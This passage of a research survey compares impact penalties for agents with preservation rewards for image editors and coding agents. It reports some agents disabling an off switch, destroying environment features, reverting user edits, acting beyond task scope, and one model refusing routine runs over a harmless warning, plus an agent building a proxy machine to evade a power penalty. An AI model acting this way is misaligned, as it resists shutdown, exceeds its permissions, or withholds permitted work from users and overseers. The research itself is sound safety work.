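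A room with three vases, each either intact or broken, has eight possible states if we ignore the agent's position and the time it needs. All eight are reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable states, breaking two leaves two, and breaking all three leaves one. Relative reachability is therefore 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while unreachability is 1 in every case. Relative reachability increases with the damage, but each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. With many vases, the tenth would add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this if someone supplied the right weights.

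*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set $\mathcal R$ of auxiliary reward functions, which needn't have anything to do with the task. If $V_i(s)$ is the most that the agent could earn from state $s$ under the $i$th of these, the deviation is

$$d_{AU}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{i}\left|V_i(s'_t)-V_i(s_t)\right|.$$

With one auxiliary reward for each vase, paid as long as that vase is intact, every broken vase would cost the same.

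This formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that a person is about to turn off. If the agent disables its off switch, it can achieve more than if it had done nothing, so a measure has to count gains to penalize this. The drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues note, is that counting gains also penalizes improvements that people would welcome.

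### What happened in the small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of baseline and deviation measure, and the table shows which combinations produced the desired behavior. Relative reachability and attainable utility share rows because their results were nearly the same.

| Deviation measure and baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
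|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, inaction | Yes | In few versions | Yes |
| The same, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |

On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance, an agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Adding a penalty with a badly chosen baseline lowered both scores to 0, because the penalty caused harm that the agent without it mostly avoided by accident.

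Tuning also helped the penalties succeed. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score, which reflected both the task and its side effects. A designer who had such a score for a real robot could use it as the reward instead of adding a penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues turned the attainable utility measure into a training method, *attainable utility preservation*. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most that the agent can expect to earn under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

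$$r(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The auxiliary rewards were random. This can work because breaking a factory's equipment interferes with nearly everything anyone might want from the factory, including whatever the designer should have asked for. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, so the designer can still correct the reward later. In one test, five random goals were enough.

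The denominator makes the weight $\lambda$ easier to interpret. In most of the test worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so it can earn no more auxiliary reward. Every $Q_i(s,a)$ is then zero, the fraction equals 1, and the agent receives $1-\lambda$ for finishing. If $\lambda$ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds and then changed one design choice at a time. Every agent in this table that had a penalty could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

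| Agent | Crate stays movable | Person unharmed | Off switch left alone | Vase stays rescued | No interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counts only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. Whether the penalty measures states or goals therefore seems to matter less in these worlds than the baseline and the treatment of gains. An agent that learned without a model of the world also disabled the off switch, because it couldn't simulate the shutdown two steps ahead.

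### SafeLife

These grid worlds have at most dozens of states and one possible accident each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at each step depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. A small disturbance can spread far across the board. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells. Disturbing the green patterns nearby does not change its reward.

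To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run each level with and without the agent and compare where the green cells end up. Some levels are partly random, so they average over 1,000 successive states from each run. They then compute how much green would have to move, and how far, to turn one average into the other. They use this score only for evaluation, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general.

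Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels without random elements, a penalty weight of 1 gave the best compromise, though the agents still did a lot of damage. Larger weights pushed them toward inaction. Other levels contain *spawners*, which keep creating yellow cells at random. On these levels, the penalized agents destroyed the spawners or the new cells to bring the board closer to its starting state, a larger-scale version of the sushi problem.

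Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. They used one auxiliary goal because learning dozens of random goals would have taken too long. A small network learned to compress the agent's view of the board into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. A second network learned how much of this reward the agent could collect from each position. The agent then trained on its task with a penalty for changing that amount. The table compares this agent with one trained without a penalty, and the last column describes a starting-state penalty.

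| Task | Reward | Side effects | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of the unpenalized agent's | Less reward, few side effects |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

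The penalized agent earned more reward on two of the tasks, even though Wainwright and Eckersley had described a trade-off between safety and performance. This was possible because neither agent had learned its task perfectly. A penalty can't improve on the best possible plan for earning a reward, but it can help an imperfect learner, perhaps by steering it away from chaotic parts of the board.

The results depend on several choices whose effects nobody fully understands. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, although adding more had helped in the small worlds. Side effects tended to increase as the agent trained on more levels, and the main comparisons tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. The penalty weight rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, because an agent that faces a large penalty before it has learned the task will do nothing.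 At a final weight of 0.5 the agent was more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving, much as some image editors learned to return their input unchanged.

### Objections and replies

Doing nothing is sometimes the most dangerous option. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. When the baseline includes a crash, the penalty also misses smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash caused by inaction. Replacing inaction with a safe default, such as following the road, should work for cars, but someone has to design a new default for each kind of task, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

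Lindner and colleagues also argue that the stepwise baseline removes too much offsetting, including some that is desirable. In their example, an agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The simulated future assumes that the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes it.

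One proposed solution keeps the inaction baseline, which allows offsetting, and rewards the agent for every step in which its task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to protect the result might also outweigh other side effects, and would give the agent a reason to resist being turned off. Many tasks also have no moment of completion. They suggest using a causal model of the task, so that the agent may undo the steps it took toward the goal but not the consequences of reaching it. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest a simpler compromise of comparing whole plans over a short period. The agent could then open and close the door within one plan, but would have no reason to reverse changes that people have come to rely on.

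Chaotic systems cause a different problem. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, whose vote decides a very close election and depends on whether he ate apricots or biscuits. If the penalty counts the election result, almost any action has an enormous impact, so the agent will do nothing unless the penalty's weight is too small to prevent real harm. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because they can foresee more of the consequences. Comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes would help, because the election was a toss-up either way and the breakfast barely changes the odds. SafeLife's evaluation score averages over many states for a similar reason, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that compared probabilities in practice.

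Even a perfect measure of impact doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each ton of waste. If one reaction releases a ton of poison and another releases five tons of oxygen, the penalty leads the agent to prefer the first. Changing the penalty's weight can shut the plant down but can't reverse that preference. The designer could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people care about, such as clean air. This would probably work for the plant, but the designer would again face the original difficulty of listing everything that matters.

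Measures based on the agent's own abilities also have a loophole. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent penalized for becoming more powerful could build a second machine, or persuade a person to act for it, without becoming more capable itself. Measuring the state of the world directly would close the loophole, but only if the measure included the right features. Under a measure of displaced mass, a tiny change in the planets' orbits over a billion years would count as a larger impact than the death of everyone on Earth.

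### Adjusting the weight during use

Lindner and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that a designer may find no safe way to tune the penalty weight. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) let the weight change while the agent works instead of looking for one correct value.

At each step, the agent has a few possible actions, one of which is a cautious default $a_0$. Several *overseers*, which can be small language models, score every action. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action is from its score for the default:

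$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|.$$

The agent takes the action with the highest value of its own score minus $\lambda_t\Delta$. The program then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the action did no harm, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. If both are 0.1, a full violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore cancel one violation, so the weight settles when about one step in ten is a violation.

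A guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After $T$ steps, the average loss is exactly

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

Above some weight $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain, so it always takes the default, which by assumption does no harm. The weight then falls again, so it can never exceed $\bar\lambda+\eta$. The average loss is therefore at most

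$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}.$$

This bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, but it is loose at first. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1, the weight starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the extra term after 100 steps is 0.11, so a target of 5% guarantees only an upper limit of 16%.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that often reward unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it, and separate calls to Sonnet counted the violations. The default action was the available one with the fewest violations. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

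| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets. The rewards varied by roughly 7 to 13 points between runs, so the last three can't be ranked, but the strictest settings clearly lowered the reward.

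The method replaces a weight that nobody knows how to choose with an acceptable rate of harm, which people can discuss. However, it has to observe harm before it raises the weight, and it lowers the weight whenever nothing has gone wrong, so the agent will keep committing violations up to the target rate. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes the method a poor fit for rare catastrophes. The method also needs a harmless default, which the highway example lacks, and overseers that score harmful actions differently from that default.

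### What developers tell agents now

Developers of language-model agents also write rules about side effects in words. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI instructs agents to work within a scope of autonomy shared with the user. The scope covers which subgoals the agent may pursue and which side effects, such as spending money or contacting other people, are acceptable. Within it, the agent should prefer reversible steps and check with the user before doing something the user might not endorse.

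Written rules handle the omelette example easily, since any language model can infer that making an omelette requires breaking eggs. They also don't require a formula for the distance between two states. But they have no equivalent of Overman and Bayati's bound, and a model can misjudge what the user would endorse. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

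Current agents can be too careless or too cautious. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests them in simulated workspaces with email and shared files. Some agents forwarded internal financial figures to outsiders or shared entire Google Drive folders without looking at the contents. But GPT-5.4, running in the agent software OpenClaw, refused 39 task runs because it treated a warning that authentication was disabled as an order to stop. The same model received the same warning in OpenAI's Codex software and carried on normally, so an agent's caution can depend on the software around the model as well as on the model's training.

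## How far the comparison between editors and agents holds

An image editor that returns the photograph untouched resembles a robot that doesn't move, but no author seems to have applied impact penalties to image editing. Chen and colleagues use a reward that comes close to such a penalty, but they base it on the causal principle of minimal change. The nearest link is in code, where Overman and Bayati used a penalty modeled on attainable utility preservation to choose between patches. The comparison that follows therefore combines two separate bodies of work and has not been tested as a whole in either.

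### Matching the parts

Suppose an editor's reward is a weighted sum of execution $e$ and consistency $c$, with weights $w_e$ and $w_c$. Dividing by $w_e$ and dropping a constant, neither of which changes the ranking of outputs, gives

$$e-\lambda(1-c),\qquad \lambda=\frac{w_c}{w_e}.$$

This has the same form as a reward with an impact penalty, which is the task reward minus a weight times the distance from a baseline. The penalty weight is the second weight divided by the first, which gives 1 for equal weights, 0.67 for weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.25 for *CoCoEdit*'s 0.8 and 0.2.

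| Editing | Agents | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Baseline state | The source is a file, but an agent often has to predict its baseline |
| Preservation measure | Deviation measure | Preservation measures often exempt the requested change |
| Relative weight on preservation | Penalty weight | Exact for a weighted sum |
| Copying | Doing nothing | Doing nothing can cause harm |
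| Over-editing | Side effects | Side effects can spread after the agent has finished |
| Edit scope | Intended effects | Agents seldom receive an explicit scope |

An unedited copy scores 0 in this form, so it scores higher than an edit whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $e/(1-c)$. This threshold is 0.83 for the imperfect edit scored earlier, which had an execution of 0.5 and a consistency of 0.4. That is why the copy scored higher at equal weights but not at weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

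Likewise, Overman and Bayati's agents always take the default once the penalty's weight is high enough, provided that every other action carries some penalty. This result doesn't apply to a perfectly clean edit, which has a consistency of 1 and therefore no penalty, so it scores higher than a copy at any weight. An agent making an omelette isn't exempt in the same way, because the penalty usually counts the broken eggs. Some agent methods do use something like a mask. In those described by Lindner and colleagues, the agent asks a human overseer which features of its environment it may change.

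### The argument for settling on the null act

Call copying or doing nothing the *null act*. The argument that both kinds of system can end up there has four premises:

1. The stated objective leaves out most of what matters.
2. A null act is available.
3. Keeping things as they are is easier than doing the task.
4. The reward adds the two aims together.

Therefore, strong optimization can settle on the null act.

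Designers add a general preservation term because the objective leaves things out. Lindner and colleagues relate these omissions to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of predicting what an action will leave unchanged as well as what it will change. The instruction "Remove the sign" doesn't mention the woman's face, and when Chen and colleagues rewarded an editor only for carrying out instructions, it damaged the rest of the picture. Preserving everything else is a sensible default for a photograph because the user chose the picture, much as it is for a room that people have arranged to suit themselves.

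Nearly every editor has a null action, which is to return the input unchanged, although a model that redraws the whole picture can do this only approximately. Krakovna and colleagues assume that their agents also have a null action, one with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, but an agent driving a car on a highway has no harmless action of this kind.

Whether preserving things is easier than carrying out the instruction depends on the environment. Zhao and colleagues found that their editor could raise consistency much more easily than execution. In a static room, a robot can also keep everything in place by standing still. But if the world changes by itself and the penalty is measured against the starting state, the agent has to act to prevent changes. The penalized SafeLife agents that destroyed spawners were preventing such changes, so optimization led them to interfere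 rather than stay idle.

The experiments support the conclusion, but copying the input doesn't always earn the highest reward. It probably did in the *CoCoEdit* run with equal weights. The base editor's published averages convert to a reward of roughly 0.67, while a copy would get 0.75 if the judge gave it full marks for quality.

The equal-weight run by Zhao and colleagues is more puzzling. A copy scored 0.50, so any edit whose execution and consistency added up to more than 1 would have scored higher. The base editor averaged 8.15 out of 10 on a semantic score that takes the lower of two similar grades, so most of its edits should have easily outscored a copy, yet training still produced copies. Among the rewards they compared, only the gated one rose steadily during training, which also suggests that training hadn't led the editor to a higher-scoring strategy.

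A likely explanation is that training compares attempts at the same request. When every attempt at a hard request fails, the attempts differ only in consistency, so the one closest to a copy of the input scores highest. Training on such requests may then make the editor copy on easy ones too. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, an imperfect learner can get stuck copying even when it could do better, whereas for an agent that plans perfectly, doing nothing is the best option once the weight is above the threshold.

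### Designs that break the argument

Gating breaks the argument by removing the addition, so a copy scores zero.

Separate rewards weaken the argument but don't refute it. ARRO still adds its two counts after normalizing them, so preservation can make up for a missed edit. *Edit-GRPO* (2026) also separates the editing and preservation objectives during training.

Requiring a minimum amount of change turns one aim into a condition. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight can stand in for a constraint, since at the right weight the penalized problem has the same best solution as one with a fixed limit. An editor's designer could impose the limit directly by asking for the least damage among outputs with an execution of at least 0.8. This would rule out an unchanged copy of the input at any weight. Tests already impose this kind of limit on code repairs.

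These designs are riskier for agents. Take the robot whose fast route has a reward of 1 and a deviation of 0.8. Under the gated product, that route scores

$$1\times(0.6+0.4\times0.2)=0.68,$$

and doing nothing scores 0. Even a route with the maximum deviation of 1 would score 0.6. If every route is harmful, the gated robot still takes one, whereas a large enough subtracted penalty would keep it still. A user can discard a bad picture, but nobody can discard a broken vase. An editor's designer therefore usually wants to rule out the null act, while an agent's designer often needs to keep it available.

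### When the result was noise

The run in which Chen and colleagues penalized only unintended changes is a counterexample. The reward ignored the requested edit, so an exact copy of the input should have earned the highest possible reward, but the editor learned to produce noise.

The argument therefore also assumes that the preservation measure can detect damage. A pixel measure would have given the noise a terrible score. If the judge can't compare noise with a photograph, noise and a perfect copy get the same reward, so training can produce either. An agent could exploit a learned deviation measure in the same way if it reached states that the measure handled badly.

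The ARRO run that added the two counts before normalizing them is more direct evidence against the argument. With weights of 0.3 for missing changes and 0.7 for unintended ones, removing a sign was not worth even one additional unintended change, which should have strongly encouraged copying. The editor got worse, but its average score of 4.35 is far too high for an editor that mostly returns copies, and Chen and colleagues report no copying.

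Too little training isn't an obvious explanation, because this run lasted 230 steps and Zhao and colleagues saw their editor collapse within 150. However, a step doesn't mean the same thing in both methods. Adding the aims makes copying possible but doesn't reliably cause it.

### Where editors and agents differ

An editor's baseline is its input file, which the program can read exactly and paste back. Krakovna and colleagues note that methods based on the starting state work well when the agent is the only source of change and the task needs no irreversible actions. A single image edit meets both conditions, since nothing else alters the photograph during the edit and the user can keep the original. The starting state is therefore the right baseline for removing a sign from a photograph, although the same baseline makes a robot take someone's sushi off a conveyor belt.

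An agent that uses an inaction baseline has to predict what would have happened if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoided that difficulty by giving their agents a perfect model of a very small world. Better predictions would not make inaction safe, however.

A picture doesn't react to an edit or change afterwards, so all the visual damage is there as soon as the editor finishes, whereas an impact penalty for an agent has to account for delayed harm. But the editor has to draw every consequence of the edit itself. When a robot removes a lamp, the room gets darker on its own. An editor can remove the lamp and leave its glow on the wall, a kind of under-editing that has no counterpart in the physical world.

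This makes changes outside the named object harder to interpret. In *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, Li and Chu (2026) observe that editors often alter related content that the instruction didn't mention. They ask whether these changes reflect an understanding of how things in the world relate or just the instruction's influence spreading across the picture. This question doesn't arise for an agent's side effects, because they really happened.

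Relative reachability and attainable utility measure damage to future options, which have no obvious equivalent for a picture. The closest equivalent is what later edits could still recover. If an edit blurs a face, a later edit can invent a sharp face but can't recover the real one without the original photograph. This loss matters mainly when someone has deleted the original or when the editor receives only its own previous output.

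Editors and agents also tend to harm different people. Amodei and colleagues suggest that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms to people other than the one who benefits. A badly edited holiday photograph mostly bothers the person who asked for the edit, who can reject it. A misleading product picture is closer to an externality, but it does harm only after someone publishes it.

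### Interference and offsetting over successive edits

An editing model has no incentive to interfere or to offset its own work when it makes a single edit, but it could have one over a series of edits if training used the wrong baseline.

Suppose the first instruction is to turn a blue jacket red, and the second is to remove a sign. If the reward compares the second output with the original photograph everywhere except around the sign, the red jacket counts as damage. If the jacket covers 4% of the picture and differs from the original by 80 gray levels, while everything else differs by 3, the PSNR is about 24 decibels. Turning the jacket blue again would raise it to about 39. The editor would be rewarded for making the jacket red in the first edit and for undoing that change in the second, just as the agent in the vase world puts the vase back on the belt. If the user had colored the jacket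 by hand between the two edits, the same reward would encourage interference, because the editor would gain by undoing the user's change.

Comparing each output with the previous one removes both incentives, as the stepwise baseline does for agents, but it allows slow drift. *MTEdit* avoids both problems by scoring preservation against the first image and all the instructions so far.

These incentives follow from how the reward is calculated, but that doesn't show that any editor has learned to act on them. The image-editor training methods described earlier all score single edits, so they wouldn't produce this behavior. The behavior becomes a risk if developers start rewarding whole conversations.

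OpenAI observed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the models were working. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The destructive behavior resembles interference, but OpenAI doesn't attribute it to an impact penalty, so the cause may be different.

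### Coding agents as the middle case

A coding agent's patch is an edit to a known text, and version control can usually restore the old version. But the agent also installs packages, runs commands and deletes files, and reverting the patch won't undo all of that.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores these kinds of damage separately. Its benchmark of about 7,400 tasks checks for task failure and for ten kinds of unwanted behavior affecting code, files or the system. The table shows three of these measures for tasks where the agent had to write the body of a function from a description. Lower is better for all three.

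| Agent and model | Altered the description | Changed the system unnecessarily | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 59.3% | 3.2% | 18.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.2% | 10.0% | 45.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2% | 9.8% | 1.0% |

These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but they still show that an agent can do well on an editing measure and badly on an impact measure. Claude Code almost always left the description alone, but it made unnecessary changes to the system about three times as often as OpenHands did with GPT-5.

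Do and colleagues also gave agents guidelines and tools designed to prevent such behavior. Unwanted behavior fell by 52% for the agent smolagents and by 32% for the agent OpenHands. Both also completed more of their tasks, so, as with image editors, more restraint didn't require doing less of the task.

Coding agents also sometimes make changes when the correct response is to make none. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and continued each one with a model playing a user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. The right response was to answer without changing any files. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. A person who checked ten of the judge's verdicts disputed three because the agents had changed only comments or documents, so the rate of serious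 edits is probably lower.

The agents in these sessions could easily have done nothing, but they had presumably received little reward for restraint. According to Lim and Neo, Kimi K3's developer suspects that training on long tasks made the model too proactive. Benchmarks may add to the problem because, as *SNARE* (2026) notes, tests of task completion count a run as successful even if the agent acted outside its scope.

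*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the scope of its task. In one benchmark reviewed by *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), removing an explicit scope statement from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Stating the scope evidently helps, so a test that always states it will miss most unrequested actions.

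Scoring rules for coding agents have begun to combine criteria from image-edit evaluation and impact penalties. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) grades agents from 0 to 4 on whether they changed only what was necessary, as a judge of image edits might. It also grades them on destructive operations and on how easily the user can roll back the changes, which are closer to what impact penalties measure.

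### What each field could take from the other

Before trusting a measure, agent researchers could calculate what an agent would score by doing nothing. This takes little effort and shows whether the scoring rule rewards inaction. They could also report task success and side effects separately, following Do and colleagues. Both suggestions follow from how the scores work, so they don't depend on how closely a photograph resembles a room.

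Editing research offers weaker evidence that restraint learned on one task carries over to others. Amodei and colleagues speculated that side effects may be more alike across tasks than main goals are. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on Python repairs, and it also made smaller repairs in Java. ARRO's training covered six kinds of edit, but the editor's overall scores improved on 16 of the 18 kinds in one benchmark. Neither result shows that restraint would transfer between, say, cleaning a room and managing a bank account.

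Before training an editor with a weighted sum, its developers could calculate $e/(1-c)$ for a sample of the base model's outputs. If the planned penalty weight is above most of these values, copying already scores higher than a typical edit. This calculation is certain, but an editor that passes the check may still collapse, as the equal-weight run by Zhao and colleagues suggests.

Editors could also use Overman and Bayati's method of adjusting the penalty weight during use. A program would generate several edits, include the source as the default, and raise the weight whenever the chosen output had damaged something. Returning the source unchanged is more reliably harmless than inaction is for many agents. But the method would guarantee only a limit on damage, so after a run of bad edits the user might get back the original photograph with no edit made.

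Their code experiment suggests a better default, because its cautious option was a patch the agent had written with little effort rather than the unchanged program. Always choosing that patch still solved 12% of the tasks, while always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29%. An editor could fall back on a conservative edit, although that edit might do some damage and so weaken the guarantee. Either version would need a judge that reliably detects damage, and nobody seems to have tried one on images.
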